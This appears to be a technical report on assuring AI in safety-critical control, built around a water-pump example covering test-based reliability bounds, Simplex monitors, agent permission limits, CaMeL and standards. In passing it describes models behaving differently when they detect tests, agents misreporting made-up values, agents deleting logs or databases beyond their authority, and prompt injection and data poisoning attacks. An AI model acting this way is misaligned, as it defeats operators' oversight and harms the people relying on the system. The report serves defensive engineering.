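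Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate it on self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and a manufacturer wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its cars do no worse:

1. The engineers state a limited belief that they can defend. In the example, they are 90 per cent confident that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers.
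2. Many distributions fit that belief. The method picks the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. If no deaths occur, this puts the 90 per cent on cars exactly 100 times safer than people, and the other 10 per cent on cars just slightly worse than people.
3. The method then updates this distribution on the miles driven.

For a test without deaths, the calculation reduces to

odds after = odds before × e^(n(p − g))

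where n is the number of miles, p is the human rate and g is the engineers' goal. A 90 per cent belief means odds of 9 to 1, and 95 per cent means 19 to 1, so the test only has to slightly more than double the odds. That takes 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the 3/n bound. If the engineers start with only 10 per cent confidence, the test must multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

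The saving therefore depends on what justifies the 90 per cent belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. The same belief would be much harder to defend for a trained model with no such protection.

The method also protects against overconfidence after a failure. If one death occurs, it requires 3.88 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. An ordinary Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely would require only 1.15 billion.

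This is only a partial answer to the 1993 papers. Even with the same 90 per cent belief that the system meets a goal 100 times better than the target, the controller allowed one failure in a billion hours would still need about 86,000 years of testing. The method is more useful for modest targets. In another example, with a similar belief that the system meets a goal ten times better than the target, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 miles. Both the car calculation and the 3/n bound assume that the probability of failure is the same for every mile and that each mile is independent of the others.

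### When the tests no longer match the operation

An attacker breaks these assumptions by choosing the inputs. Suppose the pump model wrongly keeps the motor running for one combination of readings in a million. A test with 30,000 random combinations would miss the fault 97 per cent of the time, and the resulting bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate would be correct for random inputs. But an attacker who finds that combination and can forge the readings can make the model fail every time. The relevant probability is the chance that somebody finds the fault and can deliver the input, which random testing doesn't measure.

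The attack tests on Anthropic's coding agent show how far a bound calculated from test results can be from the success rate of a new attack. Treating the 720 runs without a successful attack as independent, representative trials would give an upper bound of 0.4 per cent on the attack success rate, yet Johann Rehberger's new attack then succeeded in more than half of attempts.

Those 720 runs weren't independent either, since the testers ran each scenario ten times, which reveals less than ten different scenarios would. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that if engineers suspect their trials may repeat one another's results, a run of successes first raises confidence but eventually lowers it. A very long perfect record may mean only that the same success has recurred many times. Under some conditions, a few isolated failures can eventually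 justify more confidence than a perfect record, because they are evidence that the trials differ.

Even a test run in good faith can mislead if conditions later change. Suppose the pump model makes one wrong decision in 100,000 in ordinary weather but one in 50 during a drought. Tests based on two wet years would show only the lower rate. If drought later accounts for 1 per cent of decisions, the overall rate will be about 1 in 4,800, some 20 times worse than the tests suggested. Littlewood and Strigini warned of the same problem with conventional software, whose reliability in one environment can't be inferred from its reliability in another. With a written pump rule, though, an engineer can see which readings matter and work out what a drought would change.

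After a software update, the old tests may count for less, or not at all. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that test results support a reliability claim only for the version that engineers tested. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing a new version needs if the old results count in part. Suppose a manufacturer updates a self-driving car after the old version has completed the 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are 99 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. If they are only 80 per cent confident, it needs 170 million, more than the old version drove. The original 90 per cent belief was about the old version's design goal, and moderate confidence that the new version is no worse is a weak substitute for it.

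A utility that retrains its pump model every month may never collect enough evidence to show that any one version is reliable, regardless of what a regulator requires before accepting a changed model. Conventional software also needs retesting after a change, but engineers can often show which functions the change couldn't have affected.

A test record also loses its value if the component behaves differently under test. Volkswagen deliberately wrote conventional software that did this. Its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and fully reduced their emissions only during the test. A language model can behave differently under test without anyone programming it to. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names, and some models have generated reasoning that identified the scenario as a probable test. If a model is more careful when such clues are present, even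 30,000 successes may show only how it behaves in tests. This is less of a concern for the pump model, which receives a few numbers that look the same in a test as in service.

### Agents that succeed once and fail the next time

A conventional program that passes a test will normally pass it again if nothing has changed, but an AI agent may not. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to "flaky" tests in conventional software, which pass or fail unpredictably, and notes that the inconsistency also makes faults harder to trace because engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure. Switching off the randomness built into language models doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues did so wherever the models allowed it, and the agents' results still varied. Small differences in how computers carry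 out the arithmetic are one possible cause. Rabanser and colleagues also found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy across 15 models released over about two years.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated cockpit, in the role of the pilot who monitors the instruments and operates systems while another pilot flies. In each of the 73 tasks, the model had to handle an emergency in one of two types of light aircraft, for example by restarting a Cessna's engine in flight. A run succeeded only if the model achieved every goal without breaking any safety rule the researchers had taken from the aircraft's handbook.

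The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6 per cent of its runs, but it succeeded in all three runs for only 53.4 per cent of the tasks. Models sometimes skipped steps they had carried out in another run of the same task. The simulator always responds to the same actions in the same way, so this variation came from the models. Across all the models, most failed runs achieved the critical goals and missed only some of the others.

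Yuan and colleagues tested the models without access to the handbook's emergency procedures, so an assistant with that access might perform considerably better. They also didn't test human pilots, who use checklists because they too forget steps.

Three runs per task are too few to show how dependable an agent is. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. The tasks included refunds, insurance claims and requests for access to internal systems. A run passed only if the agent left the right records in the database and changed nothing it shouldn't have.

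| Model | Average success in one run | Tasks with 20 successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 per cent | 47.5 per cent |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 per cent | 17.6 per cent |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 per cent | 10.9 per cent |

If Opus 5 had the same 66.5 per cent chance of success on every task, it would complete hardly any 20 times in a row. Its successes are therefore concentrated in tasks it handles consistently, and an operator could try to limit it to those. Qwen's successes are much more scattered. It completed 89 per cent of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, but only 11 per cent in all 20. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customers, whose replies can differ between runs.

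Even 20 successes in 20 trials are weak evidence of reliability. The exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 14 per cent on the failure probability for that task, so as many as 14 failures a day in an office that processes 100 such refunds daily could still be consistent with the test result.

All these counts also depend on the tester recognising failures. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 84 runs that had been recorded as passes on a set of professional tasks. It checked whether the benchmark's grading program confirmed the result, whether the agent had worked out its answer, whether it had reported its work truthfully, and whether five repetitions gave similar scores. Only 19 of the 84 met all four conditions. Some of the others may have been correct answers that the agent couldn't reproduce consistently, but some contained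 values with no traceable calculation behind them. If a tester counts a made-up value as a success, the 3/n bound will be too low however many trials there are.

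## Designs that limit what a faulty or attacked component can do

A utility that can't test its pump model enough to trust it can still use the model if a simpler safeguard keeps the model from doing serious damage. The safeguard has to work even when the model is wrong or an attacker controls its output.

### The Simplex pattern

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple, verified one. A monitor switches control of the plant between them, and it must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent the harm.

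*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour to show why a monitor must act early. By then, no driver could stop the car in time. The stopping distance in metres is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *a* is the braking rate in metres per second squared. At 100 miles an hour and a braking rate of 8, that is about 125 metres, so the monitor must trigger braking while the car is at least that far from the wall. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can also keep the system within those limits from then on.

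For the town's pump, engineers could set up the pattern as follows:

1. They decide what must not happen. The water must stay below 5.0 metres, where the float switch sits.
2. They choose a fallback. The old written rule is still in the PLC and stops the pump at 4.5 metres.
3. They work out which readings are recoverable. The pump raises the level by up to 1 cm a minute and takes two minutes to stop, the monitor checks once a minute, and the sensor may read 5 cm too low. The level could therefore end up 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 cm above the last reading that the monitor accepted, so readings up to 4.92 metres are recoverable.
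4. They set the monitor's limit at 4.8 metres, to leave some room for mistakes in step 3. If the model wants to keep pumping above that level, the monitor gives control to the written rule.
5. They decide when the model gets control back, for example after the level has stayed below 4.3 metres for ten minutes. If the monitor returned control as soon as the level fell below 4.8, it might switch back and forth every few minutes and wear out the motor.

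A low tank needs the same analysis. Suppose the fire brigade needs at least 1.5 metres of water, and in the three busiest hours of a hot morning the level falls by 20 cm an hour even with the pump running. A tank at 2.0 metres when those hours begin is admissible but not recoverable, because it will be at 1.4 metres when they end. The pump has to be running before the level reaches 2.1 metres, and the written rule's restart level of 3 metres is well above that.

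Engineers have to verify the monitor and the fallback but not the model. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes. This would help a utility that retrains its pump model every month and never collects enough test results on any one version. They add that a monitor should increase confidence in a system, not replace all confidence in the main controller.

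The recoverable states take only a little arithmetic to calculate for the tank, but are much harder to calculate for an aircraft. Engineers can calculate them in advance, which makes the check fast in operation but often produces a region much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state at every check. This works better in changing surroundings, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it looks. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

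### A monitor that has saved pilots

The best record of such a monitor in service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters, which guards human pilots. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery manoeuvre. If that path comes within a safety margin of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

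Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) reports that flying into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory helped to develop an automatic system for avoiding these crashes. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014 and can prevent 98 per cent of such accidents. The saves are easier to verify than the percentage because each one is a recorded event.

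The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not begin a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling. It also must not begin one when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

In 1995, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out how long the system could wait before starting a recovery. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time than that to spare doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. According to DefenceTalk,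 the 2010 test programme included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, and engineers later adjusted the predictions and altitude margins, partly to reduce nuisance activations.

Auto GCAS doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving, so the same design could guard against a neural network's errors, though the evidence for that use is much weaker. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a learned component that helps steer an aircraft on the ground by estimating the position of the taxiway's centre line from camera images. Several monitors based on conventional algorithms check the component and are meant to keep the aircraft on the taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily. According to Assured Autonomy, the research programme's website, the monitors kept the aircraft safe in a demonstration in which the learned component had a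 simulated defect. The demonstration shows that the design can work, but not how many other defects the monitors would catch.

A monitor can also correct a command instead of switching to another controller. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a neural network that flies an aircraft with this kind of monitor. If a command would make the aircraft cross a geofence (a boundary it must stay within) or risk a collision, the monitor replaces it with the closest safe one. A separate selector gives control to a human safety pilot when the pilot asks for it or when the aircraft breaks certain preset limits. Ancel (2024) describes a NASA flight campaign in which onboard software assessed hazards and commanded manoeuvres to avoid them.

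### Limits around a language model

A language model's equivalent of the monitor is the kind of conventional safeguard that David C recommends putting between the model and its tools. The safeguard is software that allows or blocks each action the model proposes.

The software can start by accepting only a supplier number, an order number and an amount from the procurement agent. Programmers call this a typed output. As in a fixed approval workflow, the values can still be false.

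The software should also check who requested an action. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to every part of a company's computers. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. A program that checked the employee's permissions would have blocked the deletion. The directorate also recommends holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

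Permissions can change while an agent is working, so checking them once at the start isn't enough. In another of the directorate's scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool that a customer support agent uses. The agent still relies on permission decisions made when it started, and the attacker uses the agent to reach account functions and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. A central program that checks every request could stop this as soon as someone withdrew the permission.

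Credentials should cover one task and expire when it ends. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database had found a key with power over the customer's whole account. A stolen key that expires after 15 minutes gives a thief far less time to use it than one that lasts a year. In a prompt injection, however, the agent misuses its own valid key, so only a narrow scope limits the damage.

Actions that can't be undone should wait for a person to approve them. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because planted text could persuade the agent that none do. It recommends sorting actions by likely impact and how easily they can be reversed. This also keeps the number of approvals low. A manager who has to approve 300 payments a day will soon approve them without reading, but could phone each supplier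 if asked to approve only three changes of bank account a day. Where approval is impractical, a delay such as Railway's 48 hours can make an action reversible.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

These limits control what an agent may do, but within them a planted sentence can still influence what it chooses to do. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, prevents the untrusted text from choosing the steps. If a clerk asked it to pay a supplier's latest invoice, it would work roughly like this:

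1. A planning model reads the clerk's request and writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, pay. It never sees the invoice.
2. A second model reads the invoice and fills in the amount and the account number. It has no tools.
3. A conventional interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies rules that people have written. One might be that an account number for a payment must come from the supplier register and not from a document.

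A sentence hidden in the invoice in white text reaches only the second model. It may make that model return a false account number, but it can't add a step to the program, and the rule in step 4 stops the payment. The design restores much of the separation between commands and data that a parameterised query gives a database.

On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that handle things like email and bank accounts, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the protection. That is about a twelfth fewer completed tasks, a loss many organisations would accept when an agent handles payments.

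The guarantee covers only what the rules forbid, and someone has to write those rules. An attacker can still make the second model summarise a document falsely, and the clerk may believe the summary. CaMeL also works poorly for some tasks. For example, if the clerk asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the planner can't write the program without reading the email.

A related design lets the model choose only from a fixed list. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for gateways that connect small devices to a network. Language models study an attack and suggest responses, but a conventional program makes the final choice from a catalogue of ten, such as blocking an address or splitting the network into segments. The program rejects combinations that conflict or need too much computing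 power, and returns to a safe basic configuration if its checks fail.

In two runs of 500 and 1,000 decisions on replayed attack traffic, the system never activated a conflicting combination. This mostly confirms that the program enforces its own rules, and doesn't show that the responses were right. An attacker who shapes the traffic might still get the system to block a legitimate device, because blocking is a permitted response. Jamshidi and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the catalogue or the selecting program, so operators must protect those two parts most carefully.

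### One-way data transfer out of the plant

Many AI systems in a plant, such as a model that predicts when a pump's bearings will wear out, need data from the control network but don't need to send anything back. CISA recommends that the plant push data out to such systems so that they have no standing access to the plant. For data that goes to the business network, it recommends one-way transfer and intermediate storage that staff can audit.

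Software such as a firewall can restrict data to flowing one way, from the plant to the office, but an intruder may be able to reconfigure it. A data diode enforces the restriction physically. In a common design, a single optical fibre connects a light source on the plant's side to a light detector on the office side. The office side has no light source, so an attacker can't send commands back through the fibre, whatever software they have taken over. Ordinary network protocols rely on replies to confirm that data has arrived, so a diode needs special software at both ends. This software typically sends extra copies or error-correcting data, because the receiver has no way to request a lost message.

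If the language model that reads the maintenance notes is on the office side, a prompt injection can't reach the motor through the network, but it can still mislead a person, who might act on the model's advice. The diode also doesn't keep the data it lets out secret or block forged readings.

One-way transfer doesn't suit a model that controls the pump, because its commands have to reach the motor. The utility can put that model inside the plant, next to the PLC, and train it outside on exported readings. Each new version then has to enter the plant, usually on a drive that a technician carries. Updates arrive once a month instead of continuously, which gives engineers time to check the file, but an attacker could still use them to get into the plant's systems.

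### When two layers fail together

Suppose the monitor and the float switch each fail once in every 1,000 times the plant needs them. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. Now suppose that 10 per cent of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both. With p as the failure probability of each layer and β as the shared fraction, the chance that both fail is about

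βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, and the second is less than one in a million. Both layers therefore fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 10 per cent | About 1 in 10,000 |
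| 50 per cent | About 1 in 2,000 |

Adding a third layer exposed to the same shared cause would hardly reduce the risk in the 10 per cent case. Making each layer twice as reliable would only halve the risk, while reducing the shared fraction from 10 to 1 per cent would cut it to about a ninth. Separating the layers is therefore often better value than improving them.

The monitor and the model can fail together for ordinary reasons. Both may read the same tank sensor, or one technician may miscalibrate two devices on the same visit. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes how an operating system fault can crash the monitor or the verified controller, which removes the guarantee. *S3A* (2012) puts the monitor and verified controller on a separate chip from the processor that runs the complex controller. Its monitor watches both the physical plant and the computer, checking the latter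 for signs of an intrusion.

The calculation also applies when one AI checks another. Suppose an attack fools an agent 2 per cent of the time, and a second model that reviews the agent's actions misses 5 per cent of attacks. If the two fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through (0.02 × 0.05). But the attacks that fool the agent are probably the more convincing ones. If the reviewer misses half of those, one attack in 100 gets through. An operator therefore needs to know how often the reviewer catches attacks that have already fooled the agent. Models often share errors even when different companies built them, so this rate could be far below the reviewer's average across all attacks.

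The Australian Signals Directorate recommends having agents check each other's outputs. It suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The operator can keep a sentence planted in a supplier's document from influencing every agent by giving the reviewing model only the original request and the proposed action. With less context, the reviewer might reject more legitimate payments. A program that compares the account number with the register is a better second layer for that check, because the document's wording cannot affect the comparison.

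### What the protection costs

Monitors raise false alarms, and the rarer the danger, the larger the share of alarms that are false. A monitor that checks a tank every minute makes about 526,000 checks a year. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, that is about five a year. If real danger arises once in ten years, the operator will see about 50 false alarms for every real one and may start to ignore the alarms. CISA warns that alarm errors distract operators and can cause unnecessary shutdowns, and advises comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

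An attacker can also set off the monitor on purpose by forging a few high readings, forcing the pump onto its written rule again and again. That is much better than an overflow, but the utility loses the savings that justified the model, and frustrated staff might disconnect the monitor.

Even a monitor that works perfectly reduces performance. On a night with cheap electricity, the model might usefully fill the tank to 4.85 metres, but the monitor stops it at 4.8. The loss grows when the recoverable region is hard to calculate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that quick checks can become overly cautious when their mathematics is restrictive, while more precise ones need more computing during operation. The simple controller may also perform worse than the complex one, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using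 the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes, so every unnecessary switch can reduce performance further.

Some tasks have no clear boundary for a monitor to enforce. Engineers can say which water levels are dangerous, and for the taxiing aircraft they could use its position on the taxiway. Collins Aerospace asks whether engineers can always define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. If a model answers patients' questions, a program can block a prescription above the maximum dose, but recognising all harmful advice would take about as much medical knowledge as giving good advice. In such work, conventional limits prevent only known disasters, and human reviewers have to catch ordinary wrong answers.

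Finally, a fallback that nobody uses deteriorates. The town may grow until a restart level of 3 metres is too low, a hand valve may seize, and operators may forget how to run the pump themselves. CISA recommends that plants set thresholds for returning to their non-AI systems, and that their incident plans include ways to bypass or replace the AI. These measures help little if the old system no longer works. The surest way to check that it does is to run the plant on it regularly, which means giving up the model's benefits during those periods.

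### The pump with every layer in place

The utility keeps its language model in the office and its pump model in the plant, with a data diode between them:

| Layer | What it does | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Data diode | Sends readings to the office and lets nothing back | Tampering with a new model before a technician carries it in |
| Check before installation | Runs each new pump model on every rounded combination of readings | False readings; poor decisions within the limits |
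| Monitor and written rule | Take over if the model pumps above 4.8 metres, or leaves the pump off below 3 metres while the well has enough water | A false reading from a sensor they share with the model |
| Float switch | Cuts the motor's power at 5.0 metres through its own wire | A pump that stays off |
| Low-level alarm with its own sensor | Calls the operator at 2.5 metres | Nothing by itself, since someone has to act |

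Suppose an intruder poisons the archive so that the next model leaves the pump off on hot Monday mornings. The check before installation should reject that model, because it would leave the pump off at readings below 3 metres. If somebody skips the check, the water level falls by 80 cm an hour from 4.5 metres at the start of the morning. It reaches 3 metres after nearly two hours, and the monitor switches control to the written rule, which starts the pump. The level then falls by only 20 cm an hour and stays well above the fire brigade's 1.5 metres.

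If an intruder instead freezes the tank reading at 4.0 metres, the model, the monitor and the written rule all rely on the same false value. The pump stays off, and the separate alarm sounds when the water falls to 2.5 metres. The operator then has at least an hour and a quarter before the water reaches 1.5 metres, which is enough if she knows how to start the pump by hand. If the intruder freezes the reading at 3.2 metres while the pump is running, the tank fills until the float switch stops the motor. To cause an overflow, the intruder would also need someone to disable the float switch on site, because it isn't on any network.

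A forged low reading from the well is harder to handle. The written rule stops the pump when the well is low, to protect the motor, so every automatic layer will act to stop the pump, which will eventually leave the town without water. No setting of the monitor solves this, because running the pump dry and cutting off the town's water are both harmful. The operator has to measure the well by another method and decide whether to run the pump.

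Next, a contractor's maintenance note contains a hidden instruction to raise the stop level. The language model in the office reads the note but has no connection to the PLC. It can only output a repair request form with fields for the device, type of fault and date. At worst, it can request unnecessary work, perhaps on the float switch. An engineer therefore approves any work on a protective device after checking the device's own records as well as the model's request.

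If the model tries to overfill the tank once in 100 nights, and the monitor and float switch each fail once in 1,000 times, an accidental overflow would occur about once in 270,000 years, assuming the failures are independent. If 10 per cent of monitor and switch failures have a common cause that disables both, the figure is about once in 2,700 years. Both estimates are only as accurate as the assumed failure rates, and neither covers a deliberate attack.

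A poisoned model could still do harm between 3 and 4.8 metres, for example by starting and stopping the pump every minute until the motor burns out. The monitor also needs to limit starts per hour. Wasted electricity is harder to notice because it produces no dangerous readings. To detect it, the utility could run the pump on the written rule alone one day a week and compare the bills. These weekly runs would also show whether the fallback still works.

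## Which assurance regimes suit which substitution

An inspector, an insurer or a court can ask the utility's engineers to justify relying on their pump controls. An assurance regime is the set of standards, evidence, reviews and legal duties that determine whether an operator may rely on a component. Regimes differ in what evidence they require before the component goes into service and in how they handle later changes. Handling changes matters more for a trained model than for a written rule, because a utility may retrain the model every month but leave the rule in the PLC unchanged for twenty years.

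### Functional safety

Under IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels, engineers write down what a safety function must do and then show that the program does it. A trained model learns from examples, so engineers have no complete specification to check it against. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) addresses this problem and notes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

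TR 5469 sorts AI components by how an operator uses them and by how well engineers can assure the technology. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), defines these usage levels:

| Level | Role of the AI component | Example at the pump |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions automatically in a safety-related system | A model replaces the float switch and decides when to cut the motor's power |
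| A2 | Works in a safety-related system but can't make its decisions | A model checks whether the float switch is faulty |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety-related system but doesn't run in it | A model suggests test cases for the shutdown program |
| C | Isn't part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly | The pump model changes how often the float switch has to act |
| D | Has no effect on a safety function, because engineers have separated the two | A model behind the data diode predicts when the bearings will wear out |

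Level C is easy to underestimate. Suppose the written rule would overfill the tank once in ten years, and the model, with no monitor, would do so once in 100 nights. The float switch fails once in 1,000 times it has to act. The tank then overflows about once in 10,000 years with the rule and once in 270 years with the model. The switch itself has not changed, but it has to act 36 times as often. When a function has to act more than once a year, IEC 61508 also uses its scale for continuous operation instead, so the utility would have to redo its safety calculation.

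*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) summarises how TR 5469 classifies the technology itself. Engineers can develop and review a class I component with existing techniques, a class II component only partly, and a class III component not at all. A pump model that engineers can run on every combination of rounded readings would probably belong in class II, because that check makes up for some of the missing specification. A language model that decided when to shut down a plant would combine level A1 with what looks like class III, which is the hardest combination to justify. At level D the class hardly matters, since the plant's safety doesn't depend on the model.

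Flehmig and colleagues apply the scheme to a model that warns of hydrogen leaks while a ship takes on fuel. The model estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, with a margin of uncertainty, so that operators can act before the emergency shutdown is needed. Conventional logic triggers the shutdown when the hydrogen reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, about 4 per cent of the air. Because the shutdown works without the model, they place the model at level D. They note that this level also permits updates during operation.

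Level C seems a better fit. The forecasts are supposed to make shutdowns rarer, and one ISO/IEC example of level C is a technique that raises or lowers how often a safety system has to act. The model and the shutdown system also read the same sensors, so a forged reading could cause errors in both. An operator who accepted the level D label might update the model without considering whether a worse version would cause more shutdowns or fail to give a warning that staff were relying on.

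Updates are a bigger problem inside a safety function. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces TR 5469 unchanged as a national standard, continuous learning undermines earlier verification because the function's behaviour drifts from what engineers tested.

A technical report contains advice and no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against TR 5469. ISO and IEC are writing a series, TS 22440, with requirements in part 1, guidance in part 2 and examples in part 3. DIN, the German standards body, describes part 1 as a companion to existing functional safety standards in its project notice *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 will include general advice on how security threats can affect safety, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. Comments on a committee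 draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the standard as under development.

Finishing a standard does not make an unreliable component reliable enough to meet it. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) studied freight trains that run without staff and concluded, from the performance data available at the time, that a single detector based on neural networks couldn't achieve SIL 3. They suggest two independent detectors, with the train treating the track as blocked if either reports an obstacle. They would prefer one to use conventional image processing, but would also accept two differently trained networks. Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes,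 so a railway that chose two networks should first measure how often both miss the same obstacle.

### Aviation

Conventional aircraft software has to meet DO-178C, which grades programs from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. At the higher levels, they also measure how much of the code their tests run.

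Measuring how much of the code the tests run is almost worthless for a neural network. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, so a single test can run nearly every line. A badly trained network would score as well as a good one because they differ in their weights.

Learning assurance fills this gap with evidence about the data and the training. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls its version a W-shaped process. The conventional process is V-shaped: engineers work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests. The W adds a second V for the model, roughly as follows:

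1. Engineers set the requirements and define the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the component must work.
2. They collect data and show that it represents those conditions.
3. They train the model and verify it on data that it hasn't seen.
4. They turn the trained model into software for the aircraft's computer, and check that the conversion hasn't changed its behaviour.
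5. They check the data and the learning process again independently, then test the complete system against its requirements.

According to Christensen and colleagues, applicants must also quantify how well the model generalises to new data and show that it behaves stably throughout the domain, including in rare combinations of conditions. Such figures, like the bounds from random testing, don't cover an attacker who chooses the inputs.

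The rules are still incomplete. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. It covers components that assist people or work in a team with them, but not those that act alone. Industry committees are writing a matching standard, AS6983, which Christensen and colleagues still described as forthcoming in August 2026. Researchers have shown that some learned components, such as one that classifies runway signs, can meet the conventional process up to level C. Christensen and colleagues report that standard verification methods aren't sufficient above that level.

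These plans mostly concern models that finish learning before installation. The US Federal Aviation Administration likewise distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A retrained model is then a new version of the design, and the applicant has to repeat the steps that the change affects, which could be almost all of them.

Safety Nets make it much easier to recheck collision avoidance networks after retraining. The original table stays the same, so a computer can repeat the full comparison between the table and the networks and store a new set of corrections.

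### Road vehicles

Car makers use separate standards for faults and for performance limits. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a camera that stops sending images. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but don't perform well enough, such as a network that fails to recognise an overturned lorry because its training data contained none. A trained model can make many such errors even when no part of it is broken.

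ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The manufacturer has to define what the AI component must achieve, show that the data are suitable, argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor the component on the road. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) emphasises the standard's treatment of inputs that differ from the training data.

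*Taming Silent Failures* also proposes a way to satisfy ISO 26262, which grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. A complex network would carry out an ASIL D function, and a simpler monitor, verified to perhaps ASIL B, would trigger a safe state if the network failed. This seems to require too little evidence about the network. Under ISO 26262, engineers can split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts that each meet ASIL B, so they would still need evidence that the network meets ASIL B. If they can't provide it, the monitor has to meet ASIL D.

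Much of the supporting material is also recent or unfinished. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists more than twenty standards documents on subjects such as data quality, testing and risk. Several were still in preparation at the time, including ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems.

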